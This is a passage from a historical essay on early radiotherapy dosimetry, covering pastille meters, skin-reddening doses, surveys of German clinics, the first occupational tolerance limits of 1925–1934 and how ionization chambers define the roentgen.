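| Fürstenau's intensimeter | 60 F with soft rays, 150 F with hard filtered rays |

### Why pastilles stayed in use

Sichel (1906), writing from Guy's Hospital in London in *The Present Position of Radiation in Treatment*, said that pastilles had not given him reliable results, although he had taken every precaution. He had treated about 150 patients, most of them apparently for ringworm, and estimated that half the ringworm cases were cured, with permanent baldness in fewer than 1%. But he reported that Adamson, whose experience he respected, found pastilles of the right make a very safe guide.

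Sichel's description of his other colleagues' methods helps to explain why doctors came to prefer the pastille. One relied on a galvanoscope, an instrument that detects electric current. Another judged by the look of the tube and the length of the spark gap. MacLeod, at Charing Cross Hospital, counted how often the coil's supply current was interrupted and prescribed treatments of, for example, 10,000 interruptions. Sichel complained that in dosage "each man has set up unto himself a separate god". None of these methods could be carried over to another machine, whereas two doctors with different equipment could at least aim for the same tint on a pastille. Swanson likewise objected to publishing voltages, currents and times, which he thought were of no value to anyone except the author.

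Ringworm treatment also suited the pastille very well. It used one standard dose, on one part of the body, usually with unfiltered rays of medium hardness. Tint B had been calibrated against that same treatment, so it already accounted for any constant difference between how the pastille and skin absorbed X-rays. Errors came from departures from the standard conditions, such as a harder tube, a slipped holder or dim daylight, and the scalp could tolerate a dose error of about 20% either way.

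That margin was wide enough for a practised worker but rather narrow for a beginner. The 1908 article on ringworm declared that permanent baldness should never occur with modern methods of measurement. Six years later, *The Simplification of Colour-Matching* noted that some results of treatment suggested methods that were unsatisfactory, or too difficult for anyone without long experience. It still called the pastilles "wonderfully reliable in action" and blamed the reading of the tints.

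Other meters were harder to use than pastilles, which needed only a holder and a card. Kienböck's strips required a darkroom and a thermometer, Freund's solution had to be mixed fresh for every session, and Schwarz's tube meant interrupting the treatment every five minutes. Pastilles could also be used to calibrate an X-ray tube. Swanson timed how long a given tube took to bring a pastille to tint B, say 20 minutes, and then ran the tube for ten minutes to give half a dose. This was convenient, but it relied on the tube staying constant from one day to the next, which was unlikely with a gas tube.

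Later improvements were to the instruments used to read the pastilles, while the method hardly changed. *The Modern Treatment of Ringworm* (1921), a review of a textbook by Haldin Davis, still described a pastille at half distance as the best measure of dose for the scalp. Davis read his pastilles with Corbett's radiometer. The Tintometer company of Salisbury sold a similar instrument with glass standards, which the Science Museum Group's *Lovibond chromoradiometer for the estimation of X-ray dosage in radiotherapy* dates to 1915–1939.

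Pastilles were much harder to justify for treating deep tumours. Doctors used hard, filtered beams, varied the filter from patient to patient, and had no visible effect like hair loss to guide them at the depth of the tumour. In 1931 the American radiologist Portmann wrote in *A Discussion of the Methods Used for Measuring Roentgen-Ray Applied Intensity* that every radiologist should know that chemical methods could not be depended on.

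## Skin reddening as a unit of dose

Most inventors of colour meters set their scales by observing how patients' skin reacted at a given reading. X-rays turn skin red, much as strong sunlight does, and doctors call this reddening erythema. The word had entered radiology by 1897, when Paul Richer and Albert Londe described an *érythème radiographique* of the hands to the Academy of Sciences in Paris.

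The redness comes from widened blood vessels near the skin's surface. A strong exposure may cause a flush soon afterwards, but the main reddening usually takes a week or more to appear and then gives way to a tan. Since this was too late to guide a treatment, doctors used the skin to calibrate a quicker measure. They exposed a patch, noted the meter reading or exposure time, waited to see how the skin reacted, and aimed for the same reading or time with the next patient.

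The wait also delayed any warning that a tube had changed or that a new batch of pastilles was less sensitive than the last. A doctor might learn of the problem from a patient's skin two weeks later, after giving everyone treated in between the wrong dose.

Skin was an obvious reference because it was available in every clinic and damage to it stopped doctors from giving more radiation. The rays had to pass through the skin to reach a tumour, so the dose the skin could tolerate limited the dose the tumour could receive.

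In 1900 some doctors still blamed the reddening on electrical discharges from the tube and thought the X-rays were harmless. Kienböck, who later invented the photographic strips, tested this by exposing rabbits and people to soft and hard tubes. The soft tubes inflamed the skin and made all the hair fall out, while the hard ones caused no hair loss. Hard tubes run at higher voltages, so they should have done more damage if electrical discharges were the cause.

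Kienböck concluded that the effect depended on the amount and hardness of the X-rays reaching the skin. He added that skin responded in almost the same way as a photographic plate or a fluorescent screen. If so, a plate or a salt could stand in for the skin, and the inventors of the next few years relied on this assumption. He also thought that people differed very little in sensitivity. He had never met an unusually sensitive patient and doubted that any existed, and Holzknecht soon agreed.

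### Rival definitions

The term "erythema dose" seems to go back to Schmidt, the German defender of the pastille. At first nobody specified the conditions for producing one. Kienböck preferred the term "normal dose", and in 1912 he tried to clarify the vocabulary. He distinguished small, medium and large normal doses for skin of different sensitivity. The medium dose was the same as the French "maximum dose" and the hair-loss dose. People who said just "erythema dose" usually meant this medium dose, but Kienböck warned that it would not always cause erythema.

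The definitions in the table span about thirty years. Portmann quoted the last two in 1931 as examples of how loose the unit was.

| Definition | What the dose must do |
|---|---|
| Holzknecht, 3 H | Cause a slight reaction on the skin of the face |
| Sabouraud and Noiré, tint B | Remove all the hair from an area of scalp, with no reddening |
| Schmidt, tint B | Cause more or less strong reddening |
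| Kienböck, medium normal dose | Cause mild skin inflammation, though not in everyone |
| Seitz and Wintz, HED | Cause reddening soon afterwards, a light brown colour after three weeks and a clear tan after six |
| "Unit of erythema", quoted by Portmann | Cause faint reddening or bronzing within 10 to 20 days in 80% of patients |
| "Skin tolerance dose", quoted by Portmann | Make the scalp hair fall out in three weeks, or clearly redden a sensitive area on a young blonde in five to seven days |

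Sabouraud and Schmidt used the same tint on the same kind of pastille, but Sabouraud expected no redness where Schmidt expected a good deal. Similarly, three units on Holzknecht's scale were enough to cause a slight reaction on the face, yet the French doctors equated tint B with five units and reported that it did not redden the scalp.

The percentages in the printed definition of the "unit of erythema" do not add up to 100. The dose reddens 80% of patients and has no visible effect on "the other 10 per cent". Portmann then wrote of failures in a fifth of cases, so the 10 is probably a misprint for 20. Either way, a doctor who meant to give one patient this dose and saw no reddening could not tell whether the machine was at fault or the patient was one of those who do not redden.

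The "skin tolerance dose" treats hair loss and redness as signs of the same dose. Portmann objected that with hard rays the hair falls out at about half the dose that reddens the skin, that softer rays need a much larger dose to remove it, and that the softest rays in medical use never remove it. Two doctors using the same hard beam could therefore both follow this definition, yet the one who went by redness would give about twice the dose of the one who went by hair loss. The two definitions also differ in timing, since an inspection after a week would be on time for the definition based on a young blonde but too early for the "unit of erythema".

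### Hardness, field size, body region and time

Even doctors who agreed on a shade of red needed different amounts of radiation to produce it, partly because their beams differed in hardness. By Kaye's coefficients for fatty tissue, a thin layer absorbs about 43% less energy from a hard beam than from a medium beam of equal intensity, so a doctor would need 1.75 times as much of the hard radiation to deposit the same energy in that layer.

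Clinics noticed that the measured dose needed to redden skin rose once they began to harden their beams by filtering them through metal. In 1911 the gynaecologist Carl Joseph Gauss reported that he could give filtered rays beyond the usual erythema dose, as measured on Kienböck's strips, without reddening the skin. A few years later Kienböck raised the average maximum dose on his scale from 10 x to between 40 and 60 x for rays filtered through aluminium. The increase arose partly because the skin absorbed less of the hard radiation and partly because the silver in the strips made them overstate it, but nobody could tell from the reading alone how much each effect contributed.

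The size of the treated area also matters. Tissue under the beam scatters some of the radiation back to the surface, and a larger field produces more of this scatter. Cohen (1951), in *Estimation of Biological Dosage Factors in Clinical Radiotherapy*, gave a rule of thumb for it, based on his earlier work in Johannesburg:

$$D = E\,a\,T^{\,n}\,L^{-q}.$$

Here $D$ is the dose in roentgens, $T$ the length of the treatment in days, $L$ the diameter of the field in decimetres, and $a$ a factor for the quality of the radiation. For skin reddening, Cohen tentatively set $E$ at 1,000 and both exponents at 0.33. For gamma rays, where $a$ is 1, and a one-day treatment, the reddening dose is 1,000 roentgens for a field 10 centimetres across. It rises to about 1,260 for a 5-centimetre field and falls to about 800 for a 20-centimetre one, so the smallest field needs nearly 60% more than the largest to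 produce the same redness.

No doctor in the 1920s had such a formula, and it is too simple, because scatter depends on the shape of the field as well as its size. Portmann noted that a field of 10 by 10 centimetres and one of 5 by 20 scatter differently, although they have the same area. He put the difference in scatter between the chest and the lower back at about 15%.

The skin's sensitivity also varies over the body. Kienböck thought the mucous membranes were the most sensitive surface and the skin of the trunk the least, and that sensitivity fell with age. The "young blonde" in the definition that Portmann quoted is an attempt to reduce this variation by choosing a standard patient.

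The effect of a dose also depends on the time over which the patient receives it. Hermann Wintz, a gynaecologist at Erlangen in Bavaria, reported in the League of Nations Health Organisation's *Protective Measures against Dangers resulting from the Use of Radium* (1931) that a full skin dose had about 35% less effect when given as five daily portions of 20% than when given in a single half-hour. If the effect grows in proportion to the dose, the doctor would have to raise the total by roughly half to compensate. Cohen's formula gives an increase of 70% for five days. The two estimates agree on the direction of the change and roughly on its size.

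### The unit skin dose of Seitz and Wintz

Eleven years earlier, Wintz and his colleague Ludwig Seitz had made the most serious attempt to turn skin reddening into a proper unit of dose. They were known for giving very large doses in a single session, which left little room for error in the dose to the skin. They first asked whether the skin's reaction was constant enough to use as a measure.

They varied one factor at a time (the patient, the part of the body, the intensity of the rays or their hardness) and kept the other three constant. They graded the reactions and compared them with the readings of an iontoquantimeter, an early meter that measured the electric charge freed by X-rays in air. They had heavily modified theirs, giving it a different chamber and scale.

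Seitz and Wintz concluded that healthy skin varied in its reaction by only about 10 to 15%. When a patient reacted much more strongly than that, they blamed a disease of the skin or of the whole body. They may well have been right in many cases, but treating a strong reaction as a sign of illness excludes strong reactors from the healthy group, which might make that group look more uniform than it otherwise would.

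They then defined the *Hauteinheitsdosis* (HED), or unit skin dose, as the dose of hard rays that produced the sequence of reddening, light browning and tanning given in the table. This dose measured 35 "sector units" on their meter, and they called it 100%. Doctors could then conveniently prescribe a fraction of the HED, but the skin's reaction defined only the 100% point, and every other percentage came from the meter. As Portmann pointed out, a dose somewhat below the erythema dose produces no visible redness, so nobody can recognise half an erythema dose by looking at the skin.

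Seitz and Wintz wrote that another investigator with a differently calibrated instrument could do nothing with their values. The figure of 35 also held only for one arrangement of equipment: a particular type of gas tube and high-voltage machine, a current of 2.5 milliamperes, a hardness setting of 76, 2,400 interruptions of the coil a minute, a filter of half a millimetre of zinc, and 25 centimetres from the source to the skin. A clinic with different equipment had to find its own HED by exposing patients and judging whether the resulting colour was the one described.

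More exact physical methods existed by 1920, but the two doctors still preferred the skin because it was easier to use. Their unit quickly became popular in Germany. Their evidence supported it as a standard within one clinic, where the same people judged the colour every time and the same instrument recorded the dose. The experiments at Erlangen could not show whether two clinics meant the same thing by an HED.

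### Measuring what other clinics called a skin dose

The physicist Albert Bachem, then working in Frankfurt, published the first sizeable comparison in 1922. It covered five clinics: one each in Bonn, Düsseldorf and Berlin, and the skin clinic and the women's clinic in Frankfurt. He used an electroscope, a charged instrument whose pointer falls as radiation lets the charge leak away. The stronger the beam, the faster the pointer falls. For each clinic he calculated

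$$K = \frac{\text{minutes the clinic needed for its skin dose}}{\text{seconds the pointer took to fall}}.$$

Suppose one clinic's beam discharges the electroscope in 10 seconds and the clinic treats for 30 minutes. Then $K$ is 3. A beam twice as strong would discharge the electroscope in 5 seconds, and a 15-minute treatment would again give a $K$ of 3. The strength of the machine cancels out, and $K$ rises only if the clinic gives more radiation.

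If the Bonn dose is set at 100, the dose was about 70 at the Frankfurt women's clinic, about 80 at the Frankfurt skin clinic, and about 125 at the clinics in Düsseldorf and Berlin, which was close to the most that skin could take. The highest dose was almost 1.8 times the lowest. Part of the gap came from different definitions, because the Frankfurt clinics were aiming for an HED and Bonn for an ordinary erythema, which Bachem took to be a stronger reaction.

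Bachem admitted that he had not allowed for the size of the field or the part of the body, and both could have shifted his results. His electroscope's large chamber also responded to hard and soft rays in different proportions from the skin, so he had to apply a correction for each hardness. Even so, physicists and some doctors used his figures to argue against dosing by skin reddening.

In 1924, Leonhard Grebe and Heinrich Martius, of Bonn, carried out a much larger survey, measuring the skin dose at 14 German institutions on 27 machines, mostly of different types. They used the same small ionization chamber for every measurement and assumed that it responded equally well at every hardness, so they did not need Bachem's corrections. They reported the results in R, the German röntgen of 1924, which is based on the charge that X-rays free in air. Kemerink and colleagues convert 1 R to about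 0.0093 gray.

Grebe and Martius measured how much radiation each clinic delivered when it gave what it called a skin dose. The doses ran from about 300 to 1,100 R. They attributed this spread to the doctors' differing ideas of an average erythema, not to differences in patients' sensitivity to X-rays, which they had not tested.

This explains how the Erlangen result and the surveys can both be right. Skin may react quite uniformly when one team judges it, while teams that have never compared their standards settle on different shades of red. If differences between patients had been the main cause, they should have averaged out in clinics that treated many people, and the clinics' doses would have been closer. The survey could not rule out every physical cause, though, because Grebe and Martius had left scatter out of their measurements. A clinic that used large fields needed less radiation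 from the tube to produce the same redness, since scatter supplied more of the dose.

Doctors still disagree when they grade irradiated skin by eye. In *Testing the feasibility of augmented digital skin imaging*, a modern trial of skin treatments for radiotherapy patients, two experienced specialists independently graded the same patients. Both used the same standard written scale, whereas the German clinics of 1924 had no common one. One specialist put 55 patients in grade 2 and the other put 36. The result of the trial depended on the examiner, since one specialist's grades showed a difference between the two treatments and the other's did not.

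Grebe and Martius found an average of 580 R and proposed 600 R as a working erythema dose. They could round up because a broad range of doses produced reddening and tanning, with no sharp boundary at either end. Hans Küstner, a physicist in Göttingen, later surveyed clinics and found an average of 550 R. In modern terms 600 R is about 5.6 gray, and according to the skin trial, the old erythema dose was 5 to 6 gray in a single session. The average was therefore quite sound, but it did not guarantee that the dose a patient received at a particular clinic was close to it.

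### From 170 to 1,800 R

Other groups measured the erythema dose, including Bernhard Krönig and Walter Friedrich in Freiburg, and William Duane and Otto Glasser in the United States. The values published in these smaller studies ranged from 170 to 1,800 R, more than a tenfold difference. This spread was far wider than Bachem had found, and doctors' differing ideas of how red the skin should become could not explain it. A dose of 170 R is about 1.6 gray, well below the 3.9 gray that makes hair fall out, while 1,800 R is nearly 17 gray.

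Grebe tried to explain the disagreement at the first international congress of radiology, in London in 1925. He thought Friedrich's calculation contained an error, but did not say what it was. He attributed the difference from the American values to scatter. He and Martius had measured only the radiation coming from the tube, whereas the patient's skin also received radiation scattered back by the body. He estimated that scatter added 50–100% to the effect, and settled on 80%. Multiplying by 1.8 raised the survey's range from 300–1,100 R to 540–1,980 R. The new range included the American values, and Grebe regarded the contradiction as largely solved.

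Scatter could explain only part of the disagreement. Multiplying every German clinic's dose by the same average factor left the highest dose in the survey nearly four times the lowest, as before. Because the correction only raised the survey's values, it also could not account for the 170 R at the bottom of the published range.

The correction itself looks too large. In his report for the League of Nations Health Organisation, Wintz gave the skin dose for a field of 6 by 8 centimetres as about 600 r from the tube alone and 800 r with scatter included, an increase of a third. Kemerink and colleagues found that scatter added at most 49% for pelvic X-ray pictures, which use large fields but softer rays. Adding a third to the top of the survey's range gives about 1,470 R, and adding 49% gives about 1,640 R. Both are below the highest published value, 1,800 R.

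Some of the disagreement seems to have come from faulty equipment. Hermann Behnken, a physicist at Germany's national standards laboratory, later repaired the American apparatus, and the remaining differences disappeared. Investigators could not have found that fault from skin reddening alone. Two groups could report different erythema doses because of the colour they were looking for, the size of the field, the treatment of scatter, an arithmetical error or a bad instrument, and the dose figure did not show which was responsible.

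The confusion over scatter could also harm patients directly. If a doctor had read that the skin dose was 600 r and stopped treatment when a meter on the patient's skin reached 600, he would have given only three-quarters of the intended dose, because the meter also registered scatter. Wintz wrote that this underdosing happened often.

### Beans, worm eggs and fruit flies

Some researchers wanted to keep a living reference but replace the patient with something more uniform. Otto Jüngling proposed germinating beans, and Hermann Holthusen the eggs of *Ascaris*, a parasitic roundworm. James Mavor, Charles Packard and Francis Wood worked with the eggs of the fruit fly *Drosophila*. An experimenter could irradiate a large batch of eggs and count how many failed to develop. Counting is less subjective than judging a colour, and a large batch evens out differences between individual eggs.

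Portmann tried all three and thought the fruit fly the most practical in a laboratory, but he did not recommend it to clinics. The flies needed the right diet and housing, they fell ill, and their condition affected how many eggs they laid and how many of those survived. A clinic would have needed an insect-breeding room and someone to run it before it could calibrate an X-ray tube. Doctors also could not tell from an egg count what the same dose would do to human skin, so someone still had to make that comparison on patients.

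### The skin as a unit and the skin as a limit

Portmann thought living tissue was too variable to use for measuring a physical quantity. He compared this to judging the heat of a flame by how brown a steak gets. Redness, he wrote, depends on the observer's colour vision, the day of the inspection, and the patient's age, complexion and circulation. Doctors who assume that skin is constant will suspect their machines whenever a patient fails to redden. If they trust the machines instead, they have to accept that skin varies by at least 20%, too much to serve as a standard for checking the machines.

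He also objected on medical grounds that a doctor could not tell from the skin what was happening in a tumour. Radiation that reaches deep tissue is weaker than at the surface and has a different hardness, and diseased tissue responds differently from healthy skin. He noted that most skin cancers take far more radiation to destroy than normal skin does. Redness was also a poor basis for comparing methods of treatment, because the erythema dose assumed a single session, while many doctors by then divided the dose over several.

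Both objections are sound. The surveys of the 1920s support the first, and if anything Portmann understated it by concentrating on the patient, since much of the trouble came from the doctor. But the original reason for using the skin still held. Before giving a large dose, a doctor needed to know how much would injure the patient, and a reading in electrical units did not provide that information until somebody had compared it with the effect on skin.

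In 1931 Wintz welcomed the roentgen and wanted every radiologist to be compelled to use it. But he wrote that a number in roentgens lacked a natural upper limit and the "direct appeal to sense perception" that had made the HED popular. A doctor can tell from the figure alone that 150% of a skin dose is dangerous, but not that 900 r is. The right figure in roentgens also varied. Wintz put it at about 600 r for the X-rays used on deep tumours and about 2,000 r for the gamma rays of radium, and it rose further when the doctor spread the treatment out.

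Portmann conceded that radiologists needed a limit of skin tolerance, and wrote that the law and the insurance companies would hold them to one. He wanted them to state it as a number of physical units, given with rays of a stated quality, under stated conditions and within a stated time. This was sensible, since the ionization chamber would measure the radiation and experience with patients would show how much of it was safe. But doctors could find the safe number only by looking at skin, so they would still disagree about colour when they chose the limit.

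The meaning of the HED had shifted in the same way in practice. Wintz, who had helped to define it as a strict amount of radiation, reported that over the years it had come to mean only the most that normal skin would tolerate. In 1930, six years after Germany adopted its own röntgen, speakers at the congress of the German Röntgen Society asked for a second unit that doctors could understand more easily. Some suggested calling it the "tolerance dose". Wintz remarked that this was the HED under another name.

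## A safety limit written in skin-reddening doses

The people who gave the treatments also needed a limit on the radiation they could receive every working day without harm. Specialists called this a tolerance dose, a term some also used for the most radiation a patient's skin could bear.

### Rules that needed no unit

Early protection consisted of rules about equipment and habits. According to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, the Boston dentist William Rollins was the first to suggest a tolerance dose for X-rays and the first to recommend ways of shielding the tube. Professional societies took longer. The German Röntgen Society issued its first protective recommendations in 1913 and the British Roentgen Society issued its first in 1915, according to the National Bureau of Standards history.

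Slides from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission summarise the British advice. Users should enclose their tubes, check that commercial shields stopped X-rays, and never test the hardness of the rays with a hand. A qualified doctor with X-ray experience should be in charge. In 1921 a new British committee expanded this advice into detailed recommendations that also covered radium and working conditions. The National Physical Laboratory began inspecting X-ray installations the same year, according to the US National Academies.

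By 1931 there were also international rules, which Wintz compared with national ones in his report for the League of Nations Health Organisation. The international rules called for 1 millimetre of lead around tubes running at up to 75,000 volts, 2 millimetres up to 125,000 and 4 millimetres up to 200,000. Operators were to stand as far away as practicable, while the German rules set a minimum of 1.5 metres, or 2 metres above 125,000 volts. The international rules also limited staff to seven hours a day and five days a week, with a month's holiday a year. Russia allowed only four hours a day and gave two months' holiday.

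Anyone could check these rules with a ruler and a clock, but Wintz objected that they set the lead thickness by voltage and ignored the current. He calculated that at 100,000 volts, a clinic that raised the current tenfold would need another 0.7 millimetres of lead. Nobody could say whether any thickness was enough without first deciding how much radiation could safely come through.

### Mutscheller's calculation

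In 1925 the physicist Arthur Mutscheller made what Wintz considered the first attempt to quantify that amount. Lauriston Taylor's essay *Le rôle du jugement dans le domaine de la protection radiologique* (The role of judgement in radiation protection) describes Mutscheller's method. He chose several treatment and diagnostic installations that specialists at the time considered well designed and properly protected. Using improved figures for how much radiation walls and barriers absorb, he calculated what fraction of an erythema dose the operators received where they stood.

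He could do this without a physical unit because the calculation needs only ratios. Suppose a tube reddens skin 25 centimetres away in half an hour, so that it delivers two erythema doses an hour at that distance. An operator 2.5 metres away receives a hundredth of that by the inverse-square law, which comes to four erythema doses in a working month of 200 hours. To bring four down to one hundredth, a barrier has to cut the radiation by a factor of 400. With Wintz's absorption coefficient for lead at 200,000 volts, 16.2 per centimetre, the thickness is

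$$x = \frac{\ln 400}{16.2} \approx 0.37\ \text{cm},$$

or 3.7 millimetres, close to the 4 millimetres in the international rules.

Mutscheller proposed a limit of one hundredth of an erythema dose a month. An operator working 200 hours a month at that limit would take 20,000 hours, or about eight years, to accumulate one erythema dose.

Mutscheller's evidence was that the staff seemed healthy, but later accounts differ on how much radiation they had received. Wintz wrote that they absorbed one hundredth of an erythema dose a month. If so, Mutscheller's limit only described good practice in 1925, and nobody had shown that a higher dose was safe. Taylor wrote that they had received about one erythema dose a year without ill effects, and that Mutscheller then allowed roughly a tenth of that. If that is right, the staff had already received about eight times the limit without harm.

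Either way, he could count only injuries that had appeared by 1925. The Coolidge tube was then twelve years old, and some radiation cancers take several decades to develop.

### Sievert's comparison with nature

Working independently in Sweden in the same year, Rolf Sievert compared the exposure in well-protected installations with the natural radiation that everyone receives. He estimated that natural radiation would take between 1,000 and 10,000 years to deliver an erythema dose if the body did not recover at all between doses. He worked from the lower figure and judged that a tenth of an erythema dose a year would be acceptable for workers.

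That is 100 times the natural level if the lower figure is right, and 1,000 times if the upper one is. Sievert learned from the comparison how large the natural dose was, but he chose for himself what multiple of it workers could tolerate.

Mutscheller's limit comes to 0.12 of an erythema dose a year, so the two proposals nearly coincide. In 1928 the British researchers Barclay and Cox seemed to confirm them. They studied two people whose exposure over six years they thought they could estimate. Wintz cited one of their cases, a person who had tolerated 0.007 of a skin dose every day without ill effects. At 300 working days a year, that is about two erythema doses a year and more than twelve over the six years. According to Taylor, their result also came out at around a tenth of an erythema dose a year, so they must have divided the tolerated dose by about twenty.

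Studies in three countries reached similar answers, but Taylor did not think this was strong evidence. He thought the studies had only the exercise of judgement in common. The arithmetic supports his view, because each study started from a different exposure and applied a different margin, and none had found a dose at which harm began.

### Dividing a large dose into small ones

Mutscheller and Sievert treated a patient's single-session erythema dose as a total that a worker could receive gradually. This would be reasonable if small doses did the same kind of damage as a large one, only less of it.

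Wintz, in his League of Nations report, doubted that the comparison was legitimate. Extrapolating from his results with split treatments, he estimated that spreading a dose over years would reduce its effect about tenfold, and he thought that even ten times Mutscheller's rate would never redden the skin. His clinic had given mice between 6 and 60 roentgens over an hour each day, always on the same patch, and saw no reaction after a considerable time. At 60 roentgens a day, a mouse receives 600 roentgens, the usual figure for reddening human skin, in ten days.

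So the limit was safer for skin than it looked. But reddening was probably the wrong injury to base it on, because radiation could harm workers without reddening their skin. Wintz wrote that in earlier years, when protection was poorer, staff had absorbed doses about a hundred times greater, which had changed their blood but left their skin unaffected. Skin damage, and sometimes cancer, came only after years of still higher doses.

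The area exposed also matters, because a patient's erythema dose fell on a small field, whereas scattered X-rays reach much of an operator's body. Cantril, in *The Biologic Effects of Radiation*, a secret American report from the Second World War, warned that a single exposure of about 600 roentgens of gamma rays would injure the blood-forming organs badly enough to kill a person within weeks or months. The same number of roentgens reddened a patch of a patient's skin. At a tenth of a roentgen a day, a worker would take 16 years to receive that much. Cantril considered the difference in time crucial, because tissue can repair itself if the damage comes slowly enough. He added that repeated injury eventually exhausts the capacity for repair, even in tissue that seems to have recovered.

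Both limits also rested on the idea of a threshold, a dose below which nothing happens. Cantril accepted that most effects of radiation had one, but he allowed that more sensitive tests might show some effects starting from the smallest dose.

### Translating the limit into roentgens

A clinic that wanted to check its rooms with an electrical meter had to know how many roentgens made an erythema dose. As the German surveys had shown, that depended on whom one asked. If $E$ is the erythema dose and a month has 25 working days of eight hours, Mutscheller's limit is

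$$\text{daily limit} = \frac{E}{100 \times 25} = \frac{E}{2500}.$$

Taylor quotes two values for the erythema dose from the 1920s. Meyer and Glasser, in the United States, put it at about 1,300 roentgens in 1925. Küstner's German survey of 1927 gave an average of 550 roentgens, with replies ranging from 400 to 650.

| Erythema dose | Limit per month | Limit per day |
|---|---|---|
| Küstner, 550 | 5.5 | 0.22 |
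| Meyer and Glasser, 1,300 | 13 | 0.52 |

An operator who received 0.4 roentgens a day would be well within the limit by the American value but at almost twice the limit by the German one. The lowest and highest skin-reddening doses in Grebe and Martius's survey of clinics, 300 and 1,100 roentgens, would give daily limits of 0.12 and 0.44 roentgens.

The two values in the table differ partly because Meyer and Glasser included scatter and Küstner did not. If scatter added between a third and a half to their reading, removing it lowers the American limit to 0.35 to 0.39 roentgens a day, still 60 to 80% above the German one. The two groups may also have meant different things by "roentgen", since the international unit did not exist until 1928.

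Most specialists settled on Küstner's average. In 1931 Wintz converted his 550 German R into 586 international roentgens and rounded this to 600. A monthly limit of a hundredth of that dose was 6 roentgens, or 0.03 an hour. He then expressed the limit per second and rounded it to 0.00001 roentgens, which raised it by a fifth.

### The limits of 1934

The first official daily limit in roentgens came from the American protection committee in early 1934. Taylor, who had set up the committee, later explained the sum. The members took Mutscheller's limit as a tenth of an erythema dose a year, used 600 roentgens for the erythema dose and assumed 250 working days:

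$$\frac{0.1 \times 600}{250} = 0.24\ \text{roentgens a day}.$$

They then rounded this down to 0.1 because they feared people would read more precision into 0.24 than the data supported. About six months later, the International Commission on Radiological Protection did a similar calculation, got 0.25 and rounded it to 0.2.

The American rounding divided the limit by 2.4, the same factor by which choosing Küstner's erythema dose over Meyer and Glasser's had changed it. The two committees had almost the same figure before rounding, but the American limit ended up at half the international one.

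### A useful number with little behind it

Even a doubtful limit allowed people to test the lead rules. Wintz used his limit to calculate the lead needed for any voltage, current and distance. For a current of 5 milliamperes and an operator one metre away, his thicknesses agreed well with the international rules. He also measured the radiation in his own treatment rooms and found that it was below the limit everywhere, so clinics could not say the standard was impossible to meet.

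Direct measurements were less reassuring. Glocker and Reuss ran a tube at 115,000 volts behind 2 millimetres of lead, the thickness required by the international rules, and measured 33 times the permissible radiation 30 centimetres from the source. By the inverse-square law, an operator a metre away would still have received about three times the limit. They argued that diagnostic tubes ran for shorter periods, so staff could safely accept a higher rate. Having a permissible dose let them discuss how far the measured radiation exceeded it, instead of how thick the lead should be.

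Specialists disagreed widely about what dose was harmless. Schechtmann thought staff should receive no more than 1 roentgen a month, or 0.04 a day, partly because X-rays also ionized the air staff breathed. Chantraine and Profitlich accepted 0.05 to 0.1 roentgens an hour, or 0.4 to 0.8 in an eight-hour day. Wintz believed that ten times his published limit, or nearly 3 roentgens a day, was safe. He adopted the lower figure only because he thought a general standard should err on the side of caution.

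He was fortunate to have done so. Twelve years later Cantril wrote that even 1 roentgen a day would certainly lead to injury. Cantril described the original tolerance dose as a mixture of opinion and rather scant observation, with a safety factor added. But he did not think the American and international limits were too cautious, and he considered a safety factor of ten reasonable because vital organs were at stake.

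The good health of staff in good clinics did not prove that the limit was safe, because many of them received far less radiation than it allowed. Researchers measuring exposure at clinics in Cleveland and New York found at most 24 R a year, about 4% of an erythema dose, and no changes in the blood. They could conclude that 24 R a year caused no damage they could detect, but not whether 60 R a year was safe.

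Taylor defended the early limits for the rest of his career. In a 1972 statement filed with Taylor's *Proposed Rule Making* (1971), he told the American nuclear authorities that nobody had identified an injury among people who stayed within the standards, even when these were six times higher than in 1972. This is some evidence that the limits were safe, because many people worked under them. But Taylor had helped to write the standards, and he acknowledged in the statement that effects at very low doses could be too rare to detect even in a very large population.

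His own organisation became more cautious about what a limit meant. It cut the American figure by about half in 1949 and then to 5 units a year in the late 1950s, though it had seen no injuries at the old level either time. In 1959 one of its committees proposed assuming that even the smallest dose might carry some risk. On that assumption, any permissible level was "essentially arbitrary", and employers should keep doses as far below it as practicable.

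## How ionization chambers turn X-rays into a reading

The daily limits of 1934 were in roentgens, so a clinic could check exposure against them only with a meter that collected the electric charge released by X-rays in air. Physicists had known about this charge since 1896. That year, Louis Benoist, who later made the hardness gauge, and Dragomir Hurmuzescu reported that X-rays immediately discharged an electroscope. Jean Perrin sent a narrow beam between two charged metal plates, and they lost charge even though the beam touched neither of them. J. J. Thomson and Ernest Rutherford blew irradiated air past a charged wire into an insulated metal vessel. The vessel became charged, so the air must have carried the electricity there.

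Doctors made almost no use of ionization for more than a decade. In 1908 Paul Villard, who had reported the colour change in barium platinocyanide, described a medical meter based on ionization. Its pointer swung each time a fixed amount of charge had leaked away, and clockwork recorded the swings. No firm ever produced the meter. A later one by Béla Szilard went on sale in Germany in 1913.

### From one X-ray to a measurable charge

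When an X-ray interacts with a molecule of air, it knocks out one fast electron, which then produces nearly all of the ionization. As this electron flies through the air, it knocks slower electrons off other molecules, each time leaving a pair of ions, one positive and one negative. Producing a pair takes about 34 electronvolts on average (an electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt), so an electron that starts with 50,000 electronvolts can produce about 1,500 pairs.

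In an ionization chamber, a voltage between two electrodes pulls the positive ions to one electrode and the negative ions to the other. The charge that arrives changes the voltage on an electroscope or electrometer, and this change shows how much charge has been collected. A galvanometer measures the current directly, but it is less sensitive and needs a larger chamber.

More air gives more charge, so physicists divide one by the other. The result is the exposure,

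$$X = \frac{Q}{m},$$

where $Q$ is the total charge of the ions of one sign and $m$ is the mass of the air in which the fast electrons started. The electrons may finish their paths, and leave most of their ions, somewhere else. This makes the definition simple to write down and awkward to put into practice.

One roentgen is one electrostatic unit of charge (esu) from a cubic centimetre of air at 0 °C and normal pressure. One esu is $3.336 \times 10^{-10}$ coulomb and a single ion carries $1.602 \times 10^{-19}$ coulomb, so the number of ion pairs is

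$$\frac{3.336 \times 10^{-10}}{1.602 \times 10^{-19}} \approx 2.08 \times 10^{9}.$$

That cubic centimetre of air has a mass of 0.001293 grams, and in modern units one roentgen is therefore

$$\frac{3.336 \times 10^{-10}\ \text{C}}{1.293 \times 10^{-6}\ \text{kg}} \approx 2.58 \times 10^{-4}\ \text{C/kg}.$$

One roentgen of X-rays produces about two billion ion pairs in a cubic centimetre of air at 0 °C and standard atmospheric pressure. Each pair takes an average of 34 electronvolts to produce, so the air absorbs about 0.0088 joules per kilogram, or 0.0088 gray.

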